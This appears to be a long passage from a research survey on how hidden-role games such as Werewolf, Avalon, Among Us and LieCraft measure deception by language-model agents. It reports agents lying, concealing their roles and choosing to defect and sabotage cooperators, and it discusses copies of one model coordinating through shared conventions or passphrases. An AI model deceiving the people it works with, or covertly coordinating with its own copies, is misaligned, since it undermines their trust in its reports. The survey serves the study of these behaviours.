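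This strategy needs private messages and anonymous ballots. Braverman and colleagues also describe a public version, in which the detective waits until confirmed citizens are more than half of the survivors and then announces their names. This gives the citizens some chance against a mafia that is a small fraction of the population. But the mafia may well kill the detective first, and even a mafia with on the order of √R members still has a real chance of winning.

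How often each group acts also matters. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if an informed group acts in every round and an uninformed group acts in only a fraction α of the rounds, the two are evenly matched when M is about R to the power α. In ordinary Mafia without a detective, α is 1/2, so M is about the square root of R. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) reports a proof. More public votes for each secret killing would therefore help the village even if nobody learned anything new.

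These results apply to large populations, and the main theorem for one detective covers only a mafia smaller than 1/49 of the residents. For small games without a detective, the citizens' exact chance of winning under the same random strategy can be calculated by working backwards from the last rounds. In a seven-player game with two mafia members that starts with a vote, it is 8/35, or about 23%. This figure would be a misleading baseline for the seven-player Werewolf game described earlier, because that game has a seer and a doctor.

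### Labels that identify a team

A prompt can also give away private knowledge by accident. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game that uses two cards marked "good" and one marked "evil". Each player privately receives one card, and after a discussion all three vote simultaneously to elect a winner. The good team wins if a good player gets a majority, and the evil player wins otherwise.

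If the two good cards are identical, the good team wins at most 2/3 of the time. The evil player can say whatever a good player would say, so the good players learn nothing from discussion and can only elect someone at random.

Now suppose one good card reads "good 1" and the other "good 2". The labels don't affect the rules or the payoffs, but the good team can now always win. All players state their labels. The two good players tell the truth, so both labels are already taken, and the evil player has only three options:

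| Evil player's claim | What everyone hears | Whom the good players elect |
|---|---|---|
| "Good 1" | Two players claim 1, one claims 2 | The player who claims 2 |
| "Good 2" | Two players claim 2, one claims 1 | The player who claims 1 |
| Anything else, or nothing | One player claims 1, one claims 2 | The player who claims 1 |

In each case the good players elect one of their own with two votes out of three. Knowing about the labels or speaking last doesn't help the evil player.

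The labels work because they are linked. If one good player holds "good 1", the other must hold "good 2", and the evil player holds neither. An independent random number in each prompt would not work, because the evil player could truthfully announce its own number and look like everyone else. Public names such as "Player 3" don't help either if the program assigns them without regard to team.

The benefit depends on the goal of the game. In the spy game, if the spy copied one loyal agent's label, the same labels would clear only the other loyal agent. The agent whose label the spy copied would know who was lying, but the cleared agent would still have to choose between two conflicting claims.

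A similar effect occurs in Avalon when both evil players are hidden from Merlin, so that Merlin knows no more than an ordinary good player. The good team's exact probability of winning is then 5/18, or about 0.278. This is higher than 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, its chance of completing the quests without any information times the chance that the evil team guesses Merlin wrong. The role still helps the good team because exactly one good player holds it, and that player can report this privately to the mediator.

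To see where 5/18 comes from, call the players A to E, with A as Merlin. If only A claims to be Merlin, the mediator knows that A is good, so only six trios, instead of ten, could be the good team. It sends ABC, then ABD, then ABE, each with a 1/6 chance of being right. If the first trio succeeds, the evil team has learned nothing about Merlin and guesses wrong 2/3 of the time. If a later trio succeeds, the evil team can infer that Merlin is A or B and guesses wrong half the time. The good team therefore wins with probability (1/6)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/2) = 5/18. False claims to be Merlin would not help the evil team.

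The ordinary good cards in a typical Avalon deck are distinguishable, but by strong convention human players don't exploit this. Language-model agents may not follow such a convention unless their prompts state it. A prompt containing "You are villager 2 of 3" makes villagers distinguishable in the same way. The safest design gives every agent with the same role identical role text and assigns names and seats independently of roles. Designers can check for leaks simply by comparing the finished prompts, since a leak may come from a template or configuration file that they never meant the agents to use.

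### The passphrase argument

Good players could also identify one another with a secret word. Suppose all possible good players agree in advance to say a long random string at the start of the game. The adversaries don't know the string, so everyone who fails to say it is an adversary.

Carminati and colleagues use this argument to explain why the good team must commit to its strategy first. If the adversaries committed first, the good team could then choose a string that the adversaries' strategy did not anticipate, and everyone's team would become public in the first round. When the good team commits first, the adversaries know the string and can say it too. The definition also doesn't let teammates agree on secrets before the game, because nobody has a teammate yet.

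Language-model agents don't meet before the game either, but copies of one model share the same training. If two good copies independently chose the same unusual word, they would have a passphrase without agreeing on one. This would expose the adversaries only if they couldn't predict the word. In many simulations the same model plays both teams, so an evil copy could work out what it would have said as a good player and say that, much as the theory assumes. A passphrase is more likely to expose the adversaries when the two teams use different models, or when only the good agents have trained together or remember earlier games.

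There is good evidence that copies of a model make similar choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a number, with a reward only if another player gave the same answer. Two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time, compared with an average of 52% over all pairs of models and 31% for pairs of humans. Even with no reward for matching, copies agreed 58% of the time. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models often coordinate without communication as well as people do, that models from the same family agree more, and that more reasoning did not help.

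But an obvious answer makes a poor passphrase. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, 78.8% of the models' answers to the number question were "1" when matching was rewarded, so an adversary running on a different model could easily guess it. A useful passphrase would have to be obvious to only one model. Such choices exist. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model pick the same title for a shared wiki page far more often than copies of two different models do.

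Copies can also overestimate what they share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but the players have no agreed code. She can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, so without a code the sensible choice is to show the animal and end with a certain 5.

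Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, which worked when it played with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural, and the two models failed when paired. Telling models that they were playing with a copy of themselves made results worse. GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and it turned on the light whichever animal it saw. In the naming tasks of Ballestero and colleagues, the same information slightly improved agreement. The payoffs may explain the difference, because those tasks had no safe option for an overconfident model to give up.

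Newer models do better when they can write and test a complete strategy. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for cooperative games and improve them by having each program play with itself. Programs from separate runs worked well together. In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 on average with themselves and 7.3 with programs from other runs. Programs written by different model families were also compatible. This would make a passphrase less useful, since an adversary running on another model might arrive at the same convention.

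None of these experiments placed a secret adversary among the players, so it is still unknown whether copies of one model can expose adversaries in games like Werewolf or Avalon. A direct test would keep the rules and role prompts fixed and vary only which model plays the adversaries. Shared conventions would be a plausible cause if good agents identified adversaries from another model more often than those from their own, even when both models deceived independent judges equally well.

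## How hidden-role games measure deception

Deception here means any message or silence meant to give another agent a false belief. Researchers can't directly observe what a model intends, so they check its statements against what it knew, ask the listeners what they believe, count votes, or record who won. These measures can give conflicting results for the same game.

Language models have played hidden-role games since 2023, when early papers tested them on Werewolf, Avalon and Hoodwinked, a text game in the style of Mafia. The models they tested were weak by current standards. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026), ChatGPT won 22% of its games on the good side in the Avalon paper against simple programmed opponents, while a programmed good side won 38%. According to *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the Hoodwinked paper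 reported that stronger models deceived better because they were more persuasive in discussion. Later studies look more closely at what the models said, who believed it and whether it mattered.

### Four cases in the spy game

In the three-agent spy game, A is the spy, and B and C are loyal. Suppose C at first thinks A and B are equally likely to be the spy. The table shows four ways A might try to mislead C, with made-up reactions from C.

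| What A does | Contradicts what A knows? | C's suspicion of A | C accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I am loyal" | yes | 50% → 30% | B |
| Says "B can't prove that it is loyal" | no | 50% → 40% | B |
| Stays silent when C asks whether anyone knows who the spy is | nothing to check | 50% → 50% | nobody |
| Says "B is the spy" after C has privately learned that B is loyal | yes | 100% → 100% | A |

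Checking statements against the speaker's local view catches both lies, including the one C doesn't believe. It misses the remark that is true but misleading. Measuring C's suspicion catches that remark but misses the lie C doesn't believe. C's vote gives the same result as C's suspicion in this example, but votes are a coarser measure because suspicion can change a lot without changing a vote. No measure in the table catches the silence, which leaves C's suspicion at 50% when an honest answer would have raised it to 100%.

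A's win rate also depends on whom the other players accuse. If C accuses B, A wins only by accusing B too, and if C accuses A, A survives unless B also accuses A.

A player who sincerely names the wrong person as the spy is mistaken, not lying, so a test for deception has to compare the statement with what the speaker knew, not with the true roles. Language models make many such mistakes. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us. Agents that kept free-form notes invented parts of their own history at a rate of 64.5% per meeting. Giving agents a structured record of their past locations reduced the rate to 7.8%. Without such a record, a study that counts false statements would mostly count mistakes as lies.

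### Checking what agents say

In Among Us, most players are crewmates, who move between rooms and complete tasks. One or more impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

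In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 played all four to eight players. They used Gemini to classify 34,882 statements from the meetings. About 98% were directives, such as proposals about where to look next. Factual claims made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'.

Gemini also sorted the statements by type of deception. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads), 2.2% as false and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. No type of deception predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents prefer ambiguity to outright lies.

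The labels don't support that conclusion well. The published categories include no option for non-deceptive statements, and Gemini labelled the crewmates' statements too. An honest but vague remark could therefore be labelled equivocation, so 91.2% is not a rate of deception. Gemini's 86% agreement with human coders on a sample of 50 statements is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because a coder who wrote "equivocation" every time would match Gemini about 91% of the time.

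Equivocation also rose with the number of ejections in a game (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues had each agent in 100 games of Werewolf rate the honesty of its own statements, and had all the other agents judge whether it was being deceptive. This covered 7,230 statements and measured lying separately from lie detection. Self-reports can also reveal omissions and misleading truths, which a comparison with the game log would miss. But they depend on a model reporting its own deception honestly, and a werewolf might regard "I am a villager" as an ordinary move in the game rather than a lie.

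Werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. When other agents called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but only about 52% of all their judgments were correct. More conversation helped the agents somewhat, since average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% during the game, while suspicion of villagers settled at around 45%.

These detection figures are hard to reconcile. If most accusations are right, false alarms are fewer than the lies caught, so errors (missed lies plus false alarms) can't outnumber deceptive statements. Errors in 48% of judgments would then require at least 48% of the statements to be deceptive, far more than the werewolves' 31%. Either the other roles deceived more than the werewolves did, or the figures use different sets of statements or different standards of truth.

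### Asking the listeners

AmongUs-X measures deception by its effect on the listeners. Before anyone speaks in a meeting, and again just before the vote, each agent privately states the probability that each other player is an impostor. An impostor's score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion:

ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

For example, if three crewmates' suspicion of the impostor goes from 20%, 30% and 40% before a meeting to 30%, 30% and 60% after it, the average rises from 30% to 40% and ΔS is −0.10. A negative score means that the crewmates suspected the impostor more after the meeting than before it.

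Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these, all the agents in a game were copies of one model. Every model averaged a negative score in these games, from −0.005 to −0.167. The newest models tested, GPT-5.4 (−0.020), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.112) and Gemini 3 Pro (−0.156), were not among the strongest by late 2026. Larger models were better at identifying impostors but no better at lowering suspicion of themselves. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without ever deceiving anyone in this sense.

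The model with the best average, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, scored −0.005 over 311 observations, with a standard deviation of 0.150. Because the scores varied so much around an average close to zero, suspicion must have fallen in many individual meetings.

A bigger problem is that the score compares suspicion before and after a meeting rather than with and without the lie. Crewmates use meetings to share what they saw, so suspicion of a real impostor should rise whatever the impostor says. Suppose the evidence alone would raise suspicion from 50% to 90%, but a false alibi limits the rise to 70%. The alibi worked, but ΔS is −0.20. Replaying the same meeting with the impostor silent would give a better baseline.

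The simulator also makes lying harder. It checks claims about location against its record of where everyone was and can insert "LIE DETECTED" into a listener's prompt, which is help that few human players have. The negative scores may therefore be partly due to these checks.

The stated beliefs look usable, because the probabilities crewmates gave came close to the actual frequency of impostors when Mirakhor paired different models. Measuring belief changes makes sense as long as researchers can work out what caused them.

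Bauer uses an outside judge instead of the players. His game is Secret Hitler, in which a liberal majority faces a secret fascist team that includes one player called Hitler. Each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor, who secretly choose a policy from randomly drawn cards. The fascists win if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected chancellor after three have been.

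After each round, Llama 3.3 70B reads the messages and actions so far and guesses the tested agent's role. The agent scores 1 if the judge answers "liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if the judge confuses an ordinary fascist with Hitler, and 0 if the judge is right. Bauer calls the average the Deception Retention Rate. If the judge answers "unknown" three times, "liberal" once and correctly once, the rate is 80%, although the judge held a false belief in only one of the five rounds. The rate starts high simply because the judge has little evidence, and it falls as the evidence builds up.

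Bauer tested five open models. The two reasoning models, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B, concealed their roles worst, partly because pieces of their private reasoning occasionally leaked into the public chat. A better text filter might have raised their scores without making either model better at deception.

Votes test more directly whether talk mattered, but it is hard to tell whose talk changed them. AmongUs-X measures a speaker's influence by how much the other agents' voting intentions change during a meeting. This excludes only the speaker's own intentions, so every agent at the meeting gets credit for much the same change, even one that said nothing useful. The change may also be towards voting against the impostor. Across the 21 models, the influence score correlated with ΔS at −0.73, so impostors with higher scores tended to have meetings that went worse for them.

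### From winning to a tendency to deceive

Readers of these studies may be tempted by a short argument:

1. The role rewards lying.
2. The agent wins in that role.
3. So the agent deceived the other players.
4. So the model tends to deceive.

A secret role does not always reward lying. In Bauer's Secret Hitler experiments, R1 Distill 70B won 97% of its games as Hitler, compared with 54.5% for experienced human players. Hitler's best strategy is to behave like the most agreeable liberal at the table until the others elect it chancellor, and chat models learn to be agreeable in training. The same model won 59% of its games as an ordinary fascist, a role that calls for active manipulation.

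The model's words may have had no effect on the outcome of these games. Its four opponents were programmed bots that chose their moves using reputation scores, which they updated from other players' actions. A language model wrote the bots' messages but apparently did not decide their votes. If the bots could not be persuaded by what the model said, a high win rate against them is poor evidence of verbal deception.

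Winning also depends on the set-up. When models played copies of themselves in AmongUs-X, a single impostor won 6.5% of games against four crewmates. With the same models, two impostors won 54% of games against four crewmates. In the embodied version of Among Us by Ahn and colleagues, changing only the crewmates' memory and planning settings lowered the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%.

Gao and colleagues audited 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, all played with a single model, deepseek-chat. In some versions, a program estimated the players' roles from the information available to each agent and added a summary to the agent's prompt. In 200 pairs of games with matched random seeds, the good side won 20.5% without the summaries and 39% with them. The result changed in the good side's favour in 58 pairs and against it in 21. The witch, a good player who can kill one suspect, poisoned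 22 players on her own side without the summaries and 4 with them.

The werewolves became much worse deceivers as judged by wins, although the same model played them. The other results don't fit the explanation that the villagers got better at detecting them. Giving the summaries only to the good side raised its win rate to 25.3%, while giving them only to the werewolves raised the good side's win rate to 31.3%. Agents followed the summary's choice of top suspect in only about 21% of the relevant decisions. Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

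Opponents' mistakes can decide games too. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia. About half of the 882 final-stage games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already out, so the rankings partly reflect how well agents outlasted faulty opponents.

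Mirakhor tested the link between winning and deception by pairing different models in 6,798 games. Models that won more often as crewmates were better at identifying impostors, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between winning and ΔS was only 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.42. Winning correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a score that combines kills and survival. Two other rating systems gave similar results. An impostor can win by killing efficiently or by running out the clock, and a rating based on wins can't distinguish these strategies from persuasion.

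The games in which models played copies of themselves complicate this finding. Mirakhor describes the relationship between winning and ΔS in those games as flat, but the published correlation is 0.65. Weak crewmates could explain the correlation, because a model that is bad at spotting impostors will suspect its impostor copies less and lose to them more often. Pairing different models reduces this problem, so the lower figure from those pairings is the better guide. It shows that win-based ratings are a poor substitute for ΔS. It is still unclear whether these ratings also miss lies that only stop suspicion from rising further.

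### Lying on instruction and lying by choice

When a model lies as an impostor in a hidden-role game, it shows that it can lie and that it will follow a role that calls for lying. Even if it wins by deceiving the others, this doesn't show that the model tends to deceive, because the role may have required it. An impostor that announces its role, for example, has failed at its task.

In some environments, the simulator supplies much of the deception. After a kill in AmongUs-X, it gives the impostor a false alibi. For each meeting, it also offers three kinds of lie: a safe alibi, a plan to frame a crewmate, and a false sighting of the victim. A filter rejects statements in which the impostor admits the kill or places itself at the scene. Mirakhor had good reason to add these tools, since impostors without them often confessed and ended the game before anyone could study their persuasion. With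 the filter on, 54.6% of the impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% with it off, so the 54.6% partly measures the filter.

Several teams in *MINDGAMES* reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia members. Even so, one team reported win rates of 88% to 96% in that role. In the sustainability game described earlier, no secret role required lying, but agents broke their declarations more often when they were explicitly allowed to lie. Rates of lying therefore depend on what the prompt allows or demands.

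In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five agents each secretly choose to be a cooperator or a defector at the start of each of three missions. Defectors learn everyone's role. The players then pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or harms the mission. The program shuffles the played cards before revealing them, so nobody knows who played what. The players discuss the result and may later accuse someone of defecting. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't catch any of them.

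Harmful cards alone don't prove that anyone is a defector, because even five cooperators playing perfectly have about a 9% chance of producing three of them through bad luck during a mission.

The rules stay the same across ten themes, including a fantasy quest, hospital care, and insurance claims. Olson and colleagues ran over 1,000 games with 12 models. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate in four of the themes, and on average across all ten.

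| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

Results differ greatly between models and between themes. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated in the insurance theme and almost always defected in policing, so a single "deception rate" for this model would mean very little.

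Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence comes almost entirely from two themes: the fantasy game and a crime theme that reverses the moral positions, in which the cooperators are trying to complete a crime and the alternative is to give in to undercover police. In the other eight themes, Claude defected about 0.5% of the time.

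Game designers speak of a "magic circle", a space in which players suspend the normal social rules. Bluffing in poker is not fraud, because everyone playing has agreed to it. Claude's and Qwen2.5's readiness to defect in the fantasy theme fits this idea, but Gemma cooperated more in the fantasy theme than in finance or policing. The realistic themes are also card games with points, and the models may recognise them as such.

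The choice of role in LieCraft is also biased, because Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that defectors should score more on average, to make up for the greater risk. A model that defects may therefore be following the instruction to maximise its score. The model also chooses only its role, and a defector has to hide that role as part of the game. Even then, outright false statements were rare. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech as false statements, and most of the rest as general attempts at influence or shifting the blame.

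Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to defect least often but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half of the games in which it defected. When Olson and colleagues removed the refusal behavior that some open models had learned in safety training, the Gemma and DeepSeek models defected far more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. The modified models were worse at achieving their goals.

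All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Olson and colleagues left out the strongest models of that time because of cost. How current models would choose is unknown.

A better test would reward honesty as much as lying. In the spy game, the environment could offer A the same point for confessing as for getting a loyal agent eliminated. If A still lied, the scoring could not explain the lie. Researchers could then gradually lower the reward for confessing to find out how many points a model will give up before it starts to lie.

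### Signals outside the chat

If lies told in conversation decided these games, removing the conversation should change who wins. None of the three Among Us studies tested this. Mirakhor came closest by removing the structure of the debate, in which agents report what they saw, question one another, and then state how they intend to vote. According to the text, dropping these stages lowered ejection accuracy from 76.2% to 54.5%, but the chart shows a fall in successful ejections from 40.2% to 33.3%. The numbers don't match, but in both cases better-organised talk seems to help the crewmates.

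The amount of talk seems to matter less. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, crewmate victories correlated strongly with the number of ejections but hardly at all with the number of discussions or the length of the statements. These correlations could hide a benefit from talk if harder games produce more of it.

Agents could mislead one another in many ways even in a game without chat. Ahn and colleagues built a version of Among Us in the 3D game Minecraft for agents that process images as well as text. Two impostors play against six crewmates, who can talk only in meetings. During the rest of the game, an impostor can give a crewmate a false belief by pretending to work on a task. It can also wait until no witness is near before killing, run from the scene, or walk past a body without reporting it.

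Two researchers studied 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, 11 of them non-verbal. They then used Qwen3.6-27B to label more games. In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, killing only when no witness was near correlated most strongly with an impostor victory (0.43), followed by fleeing after a kill (0.41). False alibis had almost no correlation with victory (−0.02).

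Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception does. The rules of the game explain part of this result. Impostors win mainly by killing crewmates, so the number of kills will rise with their victories whether or not concealment helped. Speech also had little chance to affect who won, because the crewmates won 105 of these games, 98 by completing their missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors.

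Faking a mission is a cleaner example of non-verbal deception, since it doesn't reduce the number of crewmates. In the same 192 games, it had no positive relationship with winning (−0.07). A larger tournament with 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, suggests a positive one. The three models with the highest impostor win rates faked missions 12.6 times per game on average, and the three with the lowest did so 1.9 times. But this compares only six models, and better models may be better at many things. Kimi K2.5, with the second-highest win rate, relied more on false statements in meetings.

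These results also depend on what the environment shows each agent. Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave all agents a text description of the whole map, including the other players' last known positions, alongside the images. Much of the "visible" behaviour therefore reached the agents as text in their prompts. To limit what agents can tell one another, an experimenter has to control these observations of movements, tasks and votes as well as the messages.

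## Public messages and private messages between two agents

A designer defines a channel by choosing who may send a message, who reads its content, who sees that someone sent it, what it may contain, and when agents may send and read it. Each choice can matter on its own. Suppose that in the three-agent spy game, A tells C privately that B is the spy. If B sees that A wrote to C, B can ask C about it. If the environment allows only the messages "I am loyal" and "I accuse B", A can make the accusation but can't invent evidence for it. If the message arrives after C has voted, it can't change that vote.

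Carminati and colleagues define two standard kinds of communication, public and private, by adding R rounds of messages before each move of a game. In each round, all players simultaneously broadcast one of M possible messages. The private version adds the one-to-one messages used in their Avalon calculations, where everyone sees who wrote to whom but only the recipient can read the content.

In SOTOPIA-TOM, the workplace benchmark described earlier, an agent that is not a recipient of a direct message cannot even see that it was sent.

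| Choice | Broadcasts (Carminati and colleagues) | Private messages (Carminati and colleagues) | Direct messages in SOTOPIA-TOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Every player | Every player | Every agent |
| Who reads the content | Everyone | One recipient | The recipients that the sender lists |
| Who sees that it was sent | Everyone | Everyone | The sender and the recipients |
| What it may contain | One of M messages | One of M messages | Free text |
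| When | Simultaneous rounds before each move | Simultaneous rounds before each move | Agents take turns in a fixed order |

All agents in SOTOPIA-TOM know that direct messages are possible, so the messages are private but the channel itself is not secret.

Carminati and colleagues let the good team make M and R as large as it likes. They also assume that players have unlimited computing power. If computing power were limited, two players could exchange encryption keys in public and then use the public channel to communicate privately.

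### Matching pennies with a hidden adversary

Carminati and colleagues work out exactly how much private messages can help in a version of the game matching pennies. One of n players is secretly chosen at random to be the adversary. All players then simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The good team wins only if all n choices match, including the adversary's, so the adversary tries to differ from the rest.

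Without communication, the n − 1 good players can do no better than choose at random. They then all match with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻², and the adversary matches them half the time, so the good team wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Public talk doesn't improve this. If the players agree in public to choose 1, the adversary hears the plan and chooses 0. Vaguer plans fail too. Suppose that after the discussion, good player i will choose 1 with probability pᵢ. The adversary has behaved like a good player so far and knows these probabilities. It works out whether the others are more likely to all choose 1 or to all choose 0, and plays against the likelier outcome. The good team wins only in the less likely one, which has probability

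min(∏pᵢ, ∏(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ √(∏pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

The first step holds because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The second holds because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 for each of the n − 1 good players.

Private messages raise the good team's chance to 1/(n + 1). The easiest way to see this is to add a trusted mediator that privately tells each player what to choose. With five players, the mediator picks at random from 12 strings of five digits: 00000, 11111, and the ten strings in which exactly one digit differs from the rest. Good players do as the mediator recommends. If the adversary receives a 0, six strings are equally likely:

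| Digits of the four good players | Number of strings | When the good team wins |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | If the adversary plays 0 |
| All 1 | 1 | If the adversary plays 1 |
| Three 0s and one 1 | 4 | Never |

The good team wins in exactly one of the six cases, whatever the adversary plays. The good players often fail to match, but when they do match, the adversary can't tell which digit they share.

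No strategy does better, because the adversary can limit the good team's chance of winning to 1/(n + 1) by obeying the mediator's recommendation with probability 1/(n + 1) and otherwise doing the opposite. If the mediator gives everyone the same digit, the good team wins only when the adversary obeys. If one digit differs, the good team wins only when that digit went to the adversary, which has probability 1/n, and the adversary disobeys, which has probability n/(n + 1), so its chance of winning is again 1/(n + 1).

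As in Avalon, players with private channels can imitate the mediator themselves. If everyone knew who the adversary was, the good players could privately agree on a random digit and win half the time.

### Moves made one after another

The result for public talk depends on everyone choosing at once. Suppose instead that the players choose in order, keep their choices hidden, and can talk publicly between turns. After player 1 has chosen, player 2 announces a random digit, and all the remaining good players use it. If player 1 is the adversary, its choice is already fixed and matches the announced digit half the time. The good team therefore wins with probability at least (1/n)(1/2) = 1/(2n).

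| Players | Public talk, simultaneous choices | Public talk, choices in order | Private talk, simultaneous choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | at least 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.125 | at least 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.063 | at least 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.004 | at least 0.056 | 0.100 |

With three players, private talk adds nothing to public talk. Every string of three binary digits has at most one digit that differs from the rest, so the mediator's draw is the same as three independent coin tosses. The figures for sequential choices are only lower bounds, and with five or more players they exceed the value of the simultaneous game.

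A simulation that calls its models one at a time can accidentally turn a simultaneous game into a sequential one. This happens if the program collects one agent's final move and then lets the others talk before they move. To avoid this, the program should collect every move before it delivers another message.

### Cheap talk with two audiences

In matching pennies, the good players and the adversary have opposite interests. In a market or a workplace, interests often partly overlap, and a listener has to consider what the speaker gains from being believed. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and not binding. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons compared addressing two listeners separately with addressing them together.

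Suppose a company's agent knows whether profits are high or low. If the other agents believe that profits are high, the investor's agent will invest more and the union's agent will demand higher pay. The table gives made-up figures for what the company gains when its listeners believe that profits are high instead of low.

| Who believes that profits are high | Profits are high | Profits are low |
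|---|---|---|
| Investor | +3 | +1 |
| Union | −2 | −2 |
| Both | +1 | −1 |

In private messages, the company would claim high profits to the investor and low profits to the union regardless of its actual profits, so neither learns anything from its message. In a public message, the company gains 1 by claiming high profits when they are high and loses 1 by claiming them when they are low. It therefore tells the truth when both are listening, and both can believe it.

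A second listener can also make an honest company dishonest. Suppose that falsely claiming high profits to the investor would cost the company 1 instead of gaining it 1, because it would later have to repay money it couldn't use, and that the union's pay demands would cost 4 instead of 2. The company is now honest with the investor in private, since claiming high profits gains it 3 if the claim is true and costs it 1 if false. In public, the same claim costs it 1 if true and 5 if false. The company therefore always reports low profits in public, and the investor doesn't get the information that a private message would have provided.

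These calculations show when honesty can be an equilibrium. Listeners might still ignore every message, in which case the speaker has no reason to make its messages informative. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014) tested the theory with people and found that adding a second listener changed communication in the predicted direction. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and that receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes too little.

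Lorè and colleagues tested whether cheap talk makes language models more consistent. Pairs of agents played four games for ten rounds, choosing between two actions each time. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half the conditions, each agent first sent its partner one sentence. On average across all models, games and settings, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

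Two of the models account for most of the fall in switching. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched in over 90% of cases, often alternating between the same two actions for the whole game. An agent that tossed a fair coin every round would switch half the time. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 and 74 in Granite 3.3, but by only 15 in Gemma 2 and 8 in Falcon 3. The agents also earned more with messages, so they were not just repeating a bad choice. Much of the benefit may still come from correcting small models' unusual habit of switching so often. The experiment had only two players, so it could not test the effect of a second listener.

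### Messages made only of numbers

A designer can also restrict what agents may say. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and changed only the kind of message. Some pairs wrote in English, some sent nothing, and others had to send exactly ten numbers of up to three digits, with no explanation.

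Agents might change their play after such a message simply because they saw numbers. Buscemi and colleagues used two control conditions to test for this. In one, agents produced numbers without being told to communicate. In the other, the environment inserted numbers from an ordinary random-number generator. The researchers ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large.

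They measured how patterned the messages were by their entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −∑ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

Here pᵢ is the share of numbers sent that were number i, and m is the count of different numbers. H is 1 if all the numbers are equally common and falls as a few dominate. When told to communicate, all four models concentrated on a small set of numbers, which often included payoffs from the game. Repeated play usually made the messages more concentrated.

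The receivers' actions also varied with the numbers other agents wrote. Random numbers inserted by the environment had no such effect in one-round games, and in repeated games the apparent effect was no larger than chance would produce. Something in the agents' own messages therefore influenced the receivers, but this doesn't show that the agents shared a code. The payoffs were already in both prompts, so a sender might repeat them without meaning anything, and a receiver might react to seeing them again.

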